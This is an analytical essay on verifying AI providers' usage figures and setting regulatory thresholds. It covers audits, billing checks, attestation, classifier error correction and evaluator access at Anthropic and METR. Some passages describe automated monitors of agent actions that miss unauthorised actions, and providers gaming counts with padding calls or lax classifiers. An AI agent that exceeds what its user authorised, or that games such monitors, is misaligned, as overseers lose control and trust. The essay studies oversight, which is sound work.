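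Free speech law also limits what governments can require companies to report. California required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and what they did about them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to state their views on contested subjects. Requiring providers to report how many of their agents behaved "irresponsibly" might face the same challenge. Asking for a factual count, such as the number of refunds a model requested in March, is much safer.

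## Checking that reported figures are true

Suppose a provider reports 90,000 unapproved refunds on the monthly refund form. The invented rule's limit is 100,000, so the provider avoids a new duty. The reported number could be too low for any of the reasons in this table.

| Fault | How it could happen on the refund form |
|---|---|
| A convenient definition | The provider counts every refund under £50 as approved by a person, because the shop's owner once set that limit |
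| Excluded products | The counter covers the API but not the agents that the provider hosts itself |
| A biased sample | The provider estimates refunds from stored conversations, which leaves out customers with zero data retention |
| A faulty classifier | The list of refund tools includes "issue refund" but not "adjust balance" |
| Deliberate omission | The provider leaves out its largest retailer and doesn't mention it |

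All of these except deliberate omission can happen at an honest company, and their effects can be large. If 80,000 of the 90,000 unapproved refunds were for less than £50, the convenient definition would cut the reported figure to 10,000.

### Zalando's users and Facebook's missing data

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and hosts outside sellers. It reported about 83 million monthly EU users for its whole site, well above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. But it argued that only about 30 million counted, because only the outside sellers' part of the business made it a platform. It calculated the lower figure by multiplying its total users by the outside sellers' share of sales value.

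In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected this method. Under the Act, a person counts as a user if they have seen a seller's information, and sales figures don't show who has. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' offers, so the court allowed the Commission to presume that all 83 million had. Zalando said it would appeal.

Both figures came from the same company's records, one above the limit and one below it. The ruling also gives companies a reason to keep better records, since a company that can't support a lower figure may have to accept the higher one. Under the same principle, the refund form counts a refund with no recorded approval as unapproved.

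Zalando's dispute was public, but Facebook's error went unnoticed for much longer. Through an academic partnership called Social Science One, Facebook gave researchers a dataset for studying misinformation and elections. It contained counts of how many people had viewed, shared or reacted to links, with noise added to protect users. In September 2021, *The Washington Post* reported that the US figures had left out everyone whose political leanings Facebook could not detect, roughly half of its US users. Facebook called this a technical error and apologised.

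The missing people probably read less about politics than the rest. Suppose political links made up 10% of what the included half viewed and 2% of what the missing half viewed. If both halves viewed the same number of links, the share in the dataset would be 10% when the true figure was 6%. Researchers could not have found the error by analysing the dataset more carefully, because nothing in it showed who was missing. Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with a public report that Facebook had issued in August about its most viewed content, and found that the company's two counts of similar activity didn't match.

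### What outside researchers could check in Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic (2026) believes that its pilot with three research groups was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Anthropic started the partnerships in February 2026, choosing groups that it already had a relationship with and that had expertise its own team lacked.

Each group wrote its own questions for Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for the tool. The groups then tested the questions on public WildChat conversations, where they could compare the tool's answers with the transcripts. After a last chance for revisions and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 real conversations for each group, from a period in April and May. Its staff read every cluster before releasing the results. The researchers had about 60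 days to write up their findings.

| Group | Subject | Source of conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | How people divide work with Claude | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How users feel and how Claude behaves | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time coding agents save | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

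The Oxford figures leave out one question, which Anthropic removed entirely because of how it was worded. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff redacted descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of outputs that described misuse. The redactions were small but not spread evenly. In the Stanford study, the affected clusters were on average more than twice as large as the others. Redacting a few percent would hardly change a study of how people work, but it could matter a great deal to a regulator counting attempts to evade safeguards.

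The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Anthropic requested some corrections to how the researchers described the tool, but it could not block a finding for being embarrassing. It also published the exact outputs the researchers received, so anyone can check their arithmetic and question their interpretation.

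Outside researchers could do little to check the figures. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the raw conversations, and even Anthropic's staff saw only clusters and totals when they used the tool for research. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This contradicted earlier research, which suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The result may be right, but it depends partly on how the model that sorted the conversations decided what affects others. If it read the term generously, it could have counted an email to a colleague. Someone would have to read a sample of the conversations to check.

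The Oxford group's early results, which show that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, have a related problem. The same model rated both the user's mood and Claude's warmth from the same text, so its rating of one may have influenced its rating of the other.

METR had the best evidence from outside the tool. Its study relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, so METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two correlated, which is a useful check, but Claude's estimates could still all be too high, and that would exaggerate the time savings.

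WildChat, the public dataset used for rehearsal, contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real conversations. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewriting a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

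The partners also had to trust Anthropic's account of the sample. If Anthropic had accidentally dropped half its users, as Facebook did, the partners could not have detected it from the clusters. Anthropic did disclose that the pilot excluded business and API customers, so it left out agents such as one handling a shop's refunds, and that the Claude Code sample included only people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

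Six months passed between the first partnerships and the published results, and Anthropic found the work slow and demanding. A monthly figure needs a faster check, and the pilot is a better model for occasional studies of whether a provider's categories make sense to someone with no stake in them.

### METR's access and the dispute over publication

An outsider can sometimes find a weak figure just by learning how a company produced it. In its review of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February, METR (2026) complained, among other things, that a survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

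In October 2026, METR gained much closer access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". According to CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

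With this access, METR's staff could perhaps ask an engineer which products a usage counter covers, or find an internal document that contradicts a published total. They could not read customers' conversations to check whether a classifier had labeled them correctly. An evaluator in this position is therefore more likely to catch an excluded product or a deliberate omission than a faulty classifier.

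In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. This seems a fair criticism of any claim that METR can vouch for everything at Anthropic. But a refund form has only ten fields, and a few people could check it properly if that were their job.

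The companies and their evaluators have argued mainly about what evaluators may publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. Under the new terms in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those who carry out narrow investigations still need approval to publish. METR said its report would describe the scope,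 access and other limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Two METR reports from November, on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, show why outside checks matter. They came from a separate project that began before the October arrangement. After about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers could not have established from the public report alone.

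They can't easily check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

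In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She writes that outsiders will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication also lets other experts see which evaluators are competent, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra doubts that verification is the right goal for companies' claims about loss of control, because those claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

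Usage counts are easier to verify, because a statement that models requested 900,000 refunds in March is either roughly true or not. The trade secrets problem is also smaller, because an auditor could publish how many records it examined and how many errors it found without helping a competitor build a better model. The refund totals might still be sensitive, but the auditor could report the error as a percentage and omit the totals.

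### Repeating the count on the original records

An auditor with access to the provider's logs could test the refund count directly. It would work on the provider's computers under a confidentiality agreement and take away only its results. The audit could have four steps:

1. The auditor picks a day in March, without warning the provider in advance.
2. It runs the provider's counter on that day's logs and compares the result with the total that the provider had recorded.
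3. It reads a sample of the requests that the counter included, to see whether they were refunds and whether a person had approved them.
4. It looks among the requests that the counter ignored for refunds that it missed.

Repeating the count shows that the provider used the method it described and added up correctly, but not that the method works, since a faulty list of refund tools would produce the same wrong total twice. The auditor can find some of these errors by reading a sample of the requests that were counted. If 15 out of 300 were not refunds, the auditor would estimate that 5% of the count was wrong, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

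Finding missed refunds takes much more work, because refunds are rare. The example form lists 900,000 refund requests among 4 billion tool calls, or about one in 4,400. To be 95% confident that the counter had missed fewer than 90,000 refunds, an auditor would have to read about 133,000 randomly chosen calls that the counter ignored and find no refunds. A quicker method would be to search the ignored tools for any that take an amount of money and a customer's account as inputs, then read some of the calls to those tools.

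The auditor can do all of this without reading Daniel Holt's complaint about his kettle. The tool's name, the amount and the approval mark are usually enough, and the provider can remove the rest of the text first. Auditing a judgement about conduct, such as whether an agent exceeded its instructions, would require reading whole conversations, which would be much more intrusive. This is another reason to base a trigger on recorded facts.

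Zero data retention makes checking harder because the provider has no logs to re-examine. The auditor could run an independently written counter alongside the provider's for a day. If the totals matched, a programming error would be unlikely, but both counters could still be using the same wrong definition of a refund.

A regulator could also test the counter from outside. It could set up a fictitious shop whose agent requests 1,000 refunds through a tool with an unusual name, then ask the auditor how many the counter recorded for that account. The test would use no real customer's data. The provider must not be able to recognise the test account, or it could handle that account more carefully than others.

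No AI company appears to have published an audit of this kind for its usage figures. The closest precedent comes from social media, where Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its published figures on content that broke its rules. In 2022, EY concluded that the figures were fairly stated. This shows that accountants can audit figures produced partly by classifiers, though one weakness of the arrangement is that Meta chose its own auditor.

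Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it model access and tokens. Critics object that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. When a reported figure has legal consequences, the regulator could choose the auditor and charge the provider for the work.

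### Matching the count to bills and computing records

An audit of the logs can't detect traffic that was never logged. A good way to find it is to compare the logs with the token counts that providers already keep for billing. Providers would lose money if they left requests out of their bills and would annoy customers if they added extra ones, so both providers and customers have a reason to keep these counts accurate.

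Suppose a provider billed UK customers for 5 trillion tokens in March, but the services that its refund counter covers processed 4.4 trillion. The counter missed 12% of the traffic, measured in tokens, and the provider should have declared a similar gap on the form. If it didn't, that would suggest it had left out a product.

Matching totals would not reveal that one customer had been left out, even a very large one. A retailer whose agents issue 150,000 refunds might make only 300,000 tool calls, at two calls per refund. That is less than 0.01% of the 4 billion calls on the form, but it would be enough to break the rule's limit. The auditor should therefore also check that every billed account appears in the counter's records.

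Billing records may omit use by free accounts and the provider's own staff. Computing records include it, because every request uses processor time. But the number of tokens a processor produces in an hour varies with the model, the length of the requests, and how many requests it handles at once. Computing records can therefore show that a whole product, such as a large internal deployment, is missing from the reported figures, but they are too imprecise to show that a retailer is missing.

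Bills and computing records measure how much traffic there was, but not what the agents did. A provider could account for every token and still mislabel half the refunds that agents issued.

### Comparing the count with the tool owners' records

Payment companies can help with classification because they keep their own record of every refund that reaches them and have no reason to protect the AI provider. An auditor could choose 50 of the 2,400 accounts on the form, get the shops' permission, and compare the provider's count for each account with the payment company's.

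The provider's count of refunds would rarely equal the payment company's. A shop's staff issue some refunds by hand, an agent may request the same refund twice after a fault, and the payment company may reject some requests. Suppose that the provider's count was between 60% and 80% of the payment company's in most of the 50 shops, but 5% in one. The auditor would know to investigate that shop, which might employ many people to handle refunds or use a tool missing from the provider's list.

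This check shows that refunds took place, which the provider's records cannot, but not who approved them. It works best where a few companies handle most of the activity, as with payments. If an agent deletes files on a company's own server, that company may hold the only other record.

A comparison is informative only if both figures count the same thing over the same period. In the sources that Stein compared, the share of computer and mathematical work ranged from 30% to 92%. With differences that large, a serious error in any one source could go unnoticed. Giglietto could find Facebook's mistake because his two sets of figures came from the same company and should have matched.

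### Hardware that shows which code ran

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory (a trusted execution environment) that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. An outsider who has the program's source code can compute the same fingerprint, and if the two match, the outsider knows which program ran.

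Researchers at Google describe a system for usage analysis built on this idea in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025). It works as follows:

1. A user's device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it.
2. A key service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment, releases the decryption key only to programs on that list.
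3. A language model inside a trusted execution environment reads the text and sorts it into categories.
4. Another program adds up the categories, adds noise for differential privacy, and releases the totals.

Google has used the system with Recorder, the transcription app on its Pixel phones, to learn what kinds of recordings people make. Google publishes the code for the steps that protect users, so outsiders can check that its staff could not read the recordings and that the released totals include noise.

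Google used this method for privacy, but it could also support the accuracy of a reported count. The provider and the regulator would agree on the refund counter's code in advance. Each month, the provider would send the total with a signed fingerprint, from which the regulator could confirm that the agreed program had produced the total. The provider could not quietly switch to a shorter list of refund tools. Because the regulator would not need to see any customer's data, attestation would be especially useful for customers with zero data retention.

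Attestation doesn't establish that the program received all the traffic. A provider could run the agreed counter on 90% of its requests and send the rest elsewhere. In Google's design, the device decides which programs can open its data, which suggests a remedy. If a shop's software encrypted its requests so that only a system with the counter built in could read them, the provider could not answer a request without counting it. But the model would then have to run in a trusted execution environment. OpenAI's tests of private inference are a step toward this.

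The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that intercepts the traffic between a processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys and could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the provider under inspection has if it runs its own data centres. Seals, cameras and surprise visits could make the attack riskier for the provider, but they would require more inspectors.

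Even perfect hardware would not correct a faulty classifier. For example, if the agreed list left out "adjust balance", every attested total would be too low for the same reason.

### Which checks have a record

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss | Use on AI usage figures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers choose the questions | Whether the provider's own studies left out important patterns | Errors in the sample or in the model's reading of conversations | Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
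| Evaluators work inside the company | Whether internal evidence contradicts a public claim | Mistakes that only customers' conversations would show | No published example; METR's November reports concerned research speed |
| An auditor repeats the count on raw logs | Whether the method gives the reported total, and how often it errs | Traffic missing from the logs | No published example |
| Bills and computing records | Whether the count covers all the traffic | Refunds classified as something else | No published example |
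| Tool owners' records | Whether the actions took place | Who approved them | Stein's rough comparison of different sources |
| Attested hardware | Which program produced the total | Missing traffic, and errors in the program | Google's Recorder app, for privacy |

A regulator would not need every check each month. Software can do most of the matching of accounts to bills, so the provider could run that check before filing and report the gap. Once or twice a year, an auditor could repeat the count for a past day of its choosing and, on the same visit, compare a few shops with their payment companies. Because the provider would not know the day in advance, it would have to keep the count accurate all year.

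Someone also has to decide what happens when two records disagree. A provider might report 90,000 unapproved refunds while the auditor estimates 115,000 from a sample. The provider could explain the gap and correct the form, and be penalized only if it had known about the error or ignored obvious signs of it. Penalizing every mistake would give staff who discovered one a reason to keep quiet. If the provider couldn't explain the gap, the regulator could use the higher figure, as the Commission did with Zalando. Researchers using Facebook's data got a correction because somebody outside the company noticed a mismatch, which the company then admitted.

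## Setting a threshold on imperfect figures

An audit can establish that a provider counted honestly, but the regulator still has to compare the count with a limit. Suppose a rule requires a response when more than 1.5% of the tool calls that agents make in a month are irreversible. As a starting point, Claude judged 0.8% of the 998,481 API calls sampled in Anthropic's February study to be irreversible. That is about half the limit, so the trigger seems to have plenty of room for error.

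Whether it does depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The main text of the study gives no error rates for this label, so the example has to use assumed rates.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the sample | 998,481 | Published |
| Share of calls that are really irreversible | 0.8% | Assumed; borrowed from the published reading |
| Limit | 1.5% | Assumed |
| Detection rate (irreversible calls that the classifier catches) | 95% | Assumed |
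| False-alarm rate (ordinary calls that it wrongly labels irreversible) | 1% | Assumed |

### How a safe figure sets off the trigger

Sampling error hardly matters here, because the estimate is 0.7 percentage points from the limit. If the calls were drawn independently, the typical error is √(0.008 × 0.992 / 998,481), or about 0.009 points. If the provider sampled whole sessions of 100 calls, and all the calls in a session were alike, the error would be ten times larger, about 0.09 points.

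The classifier's errors matter far more. In a million calls, 8,000 are irreversible and the classifier catches 7,600 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 992,000 ordinary calls, or 9,920, so more than half of the 17,520 flagged calls are ordinary. The provider reports 1.75% and the trigger fires, although the true share is 0.8%, about half the limit. Increasing the sample to 100 million calls would give the same 1.75%.

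Anthropic's classifier must have a false-alarm rate below 1%, because at 1%, false alarms alone would have pushed its reading above the actual 0.8%. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applies the same reasoning to mass testing in Slovakia. It treats every positive result as false, so the share of positive results is the highest the false-alarm rate could be.

Even with the ceiling, the true share could be well below or above the published 0.8%. If all the labels were false alarms, it would be zero. If there were no false alarms but the classifier caught only half of the irreversible calls, it would be 1.6%, which is over the limit.

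Error rates for a related classifier give a sense of what is achievable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of a person. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower step reconsiders any it stops. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together stopped 0.4%. The full check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%.

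That check looks for unauthorised actions, so its rates would not apply exactly to irreversible ones. If they did, a true share of 0.8% would be measured as about 1.1% with the full check and about 9.2% with the fast filter alone. A rule that sets a limit of 1.5% therefore also needs to specify which classifier the provider must use.

### Correcting the reading

The classifier's reading mixes true detections with false alarms, and a regulator that knows both error rates can separate them. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for AI classifiers in this form:

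true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.75% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), which recovers the true share of 0.8%. The regulator could instead leave the readings uncorrected and raise the limit. With this classifier, a true share of 1.5% produces a reading of 2.41%, so the limit would be 2.41%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Suppose the regulator assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the real rate is 0.5%, the reading is 1.26%, and the formula turns it into about 0.27%, a third of the true share. If the real rate is 2%, the formula gives 1.86% and the trigger fires wrongly again. An error in the detection rate matters much less at these levels. If the classifier catches 85% of irreversible calls instead of the assumed 95%, the corrected share is 0.71%.

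Someone therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate by checking calls by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains after the correction. It has one term for the size of the main sample and one for each set of hand-checked cases. With nearly a million calls in the main sample, the first term is close to zero. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that checkers also label 100 irreversible calls.

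| Ordinary calls checked by hand | 95% range for a corrected share of 0.8% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15% to 1.45% |
| 10,000 | 0.59% to 1.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.72% to 0.88% |

Even with a thousand checks, the range runs almost from zero to the limit. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot of about ten cases of each kind, then more checks on whichever kind adds more uncertainty. Here that means checking about 57 ordinary calls for every irreversible one.

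The correction can give impossible results when the false-alarm rate is estimated from too few hand-checked cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether AI recommenders suggest items missing from a catalogue, based the rate for one catalogue on three hand-labelled cases, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a trigger shouldn't treat such a zero as evidence of low risk. It arises when the uncorrected share is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, which usually means that the estimate is wrong.

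A weak classifier makes all these problems worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a classifier catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 40% of the others, the formula divides by the difference, 0.2, which multiplies any error in the reading by five. Classifiers are more likely to be this weak on questions about an agent's conduct, such as whether it exceeded its instructions, than on questions about which tool it called.

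The same dispute arose in medicine early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers tested residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, they eventually estimated that 1.2% had been infected, with a range of 0.7% to 1.8%. A reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty about the test's errors gave a range of 0% to 2.1%. The test's false-alarm rate was probably about 0.5%, but could plausibly have been as high as 1.2%, enough to account for the entire estimate. A county with a rule to act at 1.5% could not have determined from that survey whether to act.

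### When the classifier reports nothing

If a classifier cannot detect a problem, no formula can correct its count of zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. An automated gate marked each test conversation as a pass or a fail. In one batch of 100, it failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

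The model that scored the conversations had detected many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 were about faults in the order confirmation or the shopping cart. But the scoring form had only three categories, and 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

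The evidence comes from one company's agent in mostly artificial conversations, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But the same failure could easily occur in a refund trigger. If the provider's list has no category for "refund without approval", the classifier may file such refunds under "customer service", and the regulator will keep seeing a count of zero. Checkers should therefore read some calls from every category, including those that look harmless.

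Error rates also go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains sound when the mix of cases changes, unlike some rival methods that give narrower ranges. But it assumes the classifier makes mistakes on each kind of call at the same rate as before. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% for coding calls and 2% for customer-service calls, and customer service grows from 10% to 40% of traffic, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 0.65% to 1.1%. The reading then goes up by nearly half a percentage point even if no agent behaves differently. Checkers would have to measure the error rates again whenever the mix of work changes substantially, and separately for each large industry.

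### Rare uses and privacy limits

Suppose 40 businesses use agents to adjust chemical doses at water treatment plants, and these agents make 300 such calls a month. A provider that reports only activities with at least 50 accounts would omit this one. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its February study, which does not show tasks that only a few customers perform. The higher minimums that Anthropic plans for its research releases would hide more of these tasks.

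The overall share wouldn't reveal the activity either. If the provider processes 4 billion calls a month, 300 calls would not visibly change that share. A random sample of a million calls would have only about a 7% chance of including any of the 300.

Differential privacy also hides small uses, because the noise that protects a user can be larger than a small count. With a cap of 1,000 calls per user and an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 1,000, or about 1,400 calls. That is an error of 0.14% on a count of a million, but a count of 300 would be published as zero or negative 37% of the time. An activity that nobody carried out would show 300 calls or more just as often.

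The cap can distort a total more than the noise does. A retailer whose agents issue 150,000 refunds would add only 1,000 to the count. Raising the cap to 150,000 would include all the refunds, but the standard deviation would rise to about 210,000, too large for a rule with a limit of 100,000. Liu and colleagues avoid this trade-off by protecting single conversations, and leave protecting a user's whole record as an open problem. A regulator that receives totals in confidence doesn't need as much noise, so the provider could file an exact total and add noise only to what it publishes.

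### Shares and counts under growth

The example rule uses a share, which can change even when the number of irreversible actions does not. If agents make 1,000 calls and eight are irreversible, the share is 0.8%. If a better model then does the same work with half as many ordinary calls, the eight are among 504 and the share rises to 1.59%, so the trigger fires because the agents became more efficient.

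A count has the opposite weakness, because it can cross its limit when only traffic has grown. At 4 billion calls a month, a share of 0.8% is 32 million irreversible calls, and a limit of 1.5% is 60 million. If traffic doubles and the share stays the same, the count reaches 64 million and crosses the limit. Traffic could realistically double, since Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and the middle of 2026.

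The count still seems the better basis for most triggers. If agents send twice as many emails that can't be recalled, people will probably receive about twice as many mistaken ones, regardless of how many file searches the agents run. Growth alone will eventually push the count past a fixed limit, but a regulator can address this by reviewing the limit every year. The share is still useful for explaining a rise in the count, because it shows whether agents are doing more of everything or moving into riskier work.

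Counts need the same correction as shares. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 4 billion calls produce about 40 million false alarms, more than the 32 million calls that are actually irreversible.

### Late figures

Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers used conversations from April and May 2026, and its results appeared in August. If a count had been at 40% of its limit when the sampling ended and had grown 38% a month, as Codex's weekly users did, it would have passed the limit within three months, before anyone outside the company saw the count.

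Much of that delay came from research work that a standing counter would not need, such as designing questions and reviewing every cluster. A monthly form filed two weeks after the month ends would be much faster, but the average call it counts would already be a month old. If usage grows 38% a month, a provider whose form shows 73% of the limit may already be at the limit on the day it files. The regulator could set an early-warning level at about 70% of the limit and lower it when growth speeds up.

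### Planted calls and reluctant providers

Outsiders could try to set off the trigger with planted conversations. Anthropic relies on certain obstacles to keep such conversations out of its research, but these would mostly disappear because a monthly trigger publishes its question and runs all the time. Random sampling does not help, because planted calls are as likely to be sampled as real ones.

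If 0.8% of 4 billion calls were irreversible, an attacker would need to add about 28 million more irreversible calls to raise the share to 1.5%. At a tenth of a cent per call, that would cost $28,000, which a competitor might be willing to pay. The calls wouldn't have to do anything, because the provider can't see whether a tool described as sending money actually does so. Counting at most 1,000 calls per account would force the attacker to open 28,000 accounts, but it would also undercount large honest customers. The provider could report the total with and without the cap. A sudden gap between the two would show that a few accounts were responsible, and the regulator could ask who they were before acting.

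Providers have a stronger and more lasting motive to push the figure down. Some ways of doing so involve no false statement:

- A provider with a true share of 2% could have its agents make a third more harmless calls, such as rereading files, and the share would fall to 1.5%.
- A single tool call could send 500 emails and count as one irreversible action.
- A laxer classifier would lower the reading. If it caught half of the irreversible calls instead of 95%, and had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a true share of 2% would read as 1.39% instead of 2.29%.

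Extra file reads don't lower a count, and batching doesn't lower a count of emails as it would a count of calls. Correcting for the classifier's errors removes the reward for a lax classifier, provided that somebody independent measures the detection rate. With the right rates, the formula corrects the measured 1.39% back to 2%.

Some attempts to stay under the limit would be welcome. For example, a provider might persuade its customers to hold each email for ten minutes so that a person can cancel it. Those calls would then be reversible, so the count of irreversible calls would fall and fewer mistakes would reach recipients.

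### Triggers already in use

Claude Code's auto mode contains a small deployment trigger. According to Anthropic, if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process. The trigger responds to what the agent does, and it works with an imperfect classifier partly because a mistake does little harm, since the agent usually tries another way after a wrong block. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to produce an expected 20 false alarms.

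The trigger is weaker against real danger. If the check catches 83% of dangerous actions and each catch is independent, it would block all of the first three only 57% of the time. But its errors are probably not independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to, and it could repeat this error throughout a session.

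The main AI statutes in Europe and the United States do not base any duty on a count of agents' actions. The closest rules count people or businesses, such as the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users for online platforms and the AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users for general-purpose models. Financial regulators count large trades and cash transactions. All of these counts can be disputed, as Zalando showed, but none needs a model to classify each event. A trigger for irreversible actions would be harder to run, which is a reason to base it on recorded facts, such as the tool and the amount, where possible.

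### A version of the rule that the figures can support

The rule might now require a provider to respond when its agents make more than 60 million irreversible calls in a month. It would need several more terms to be workable.

The rule should define irreversibility as a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the customer could undo the action within a day without anyone else's help. A provider that changes its classifier should report the results from both versions, as on the refund form.

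The provider should publish the detection and false-alarm rates, with the number of hand-checked calls behind each. Ten thousand checks at a minute each would take about 170 hours, a month's work for one person. Checkers should label each call before seeing the classifier's answer. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed that answer, which the paper acknowledges pulls people towards agreement.

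Privacy makes these checks difficult. Anthropic says it could not manually inspect the customer data behind its February figures. Checkers could work mostly from the tool's name and settings, as the refund auditor would. Tests on employees' own calls are easier to arrange, but employees may use agents differently from customers.

With 10,000 ordinary calls checked, a corrected share near 1.5% is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way. At 4 billion calls, that turns the limit of 60 million into a band from about 52 to 68 million. A count below the band triggers nothing. If the count falls inside the band, the provider checks more calls by hand and an auditor examines the count. If it rises above the band, the duty begins, and it ends only when the count has stayed below the band for, say, three months, so that a provider near the limit doesn't keep moving in and out of the duty. Waiting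 for two high readings in a row would protect against a chance spike but not against a faulty classifier, which would make the same mistake both times.

The threshold for each response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary audit does little harm, so audits can start early. Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it would have to comply with such a rule, but its data on how experienced users supervise agents give the argument some support. After a false alarm, asking a provider to show how its customers can monitor and stop their agents would do less damage than requiring human approval of every action.

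Even if the total is reliable, the regulator should not use individual labels to punish customers. In the study of recommenders, the classifier made 8 false alarms and 16 misses. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points even though 24 individual labels were wrong.

Rare, severe uses, such as the agents at the water plants, need a separate confidential channel with no account minimum, no noise and no sampling. This channel would cover dangerous activity before anything goes wrong, whereas incident reports cover cases in which something already has. A single confirmed case could be enough to trigger a response.

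Running a classifier on all 4 billion calls a month would not work, because a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce 16 million false alarms. A program could first pick out calls to tools that control industrial equipment, which might number 40,000. If 300 of those were real cases and the same classifier caught 83% of them, it would produce about 250 correct alerts and 160 false ones. A small team could review roughly 400 alerts a month. This method would still miss about 50 of the 300 real cases, and any plant whose tool had a misleading name.

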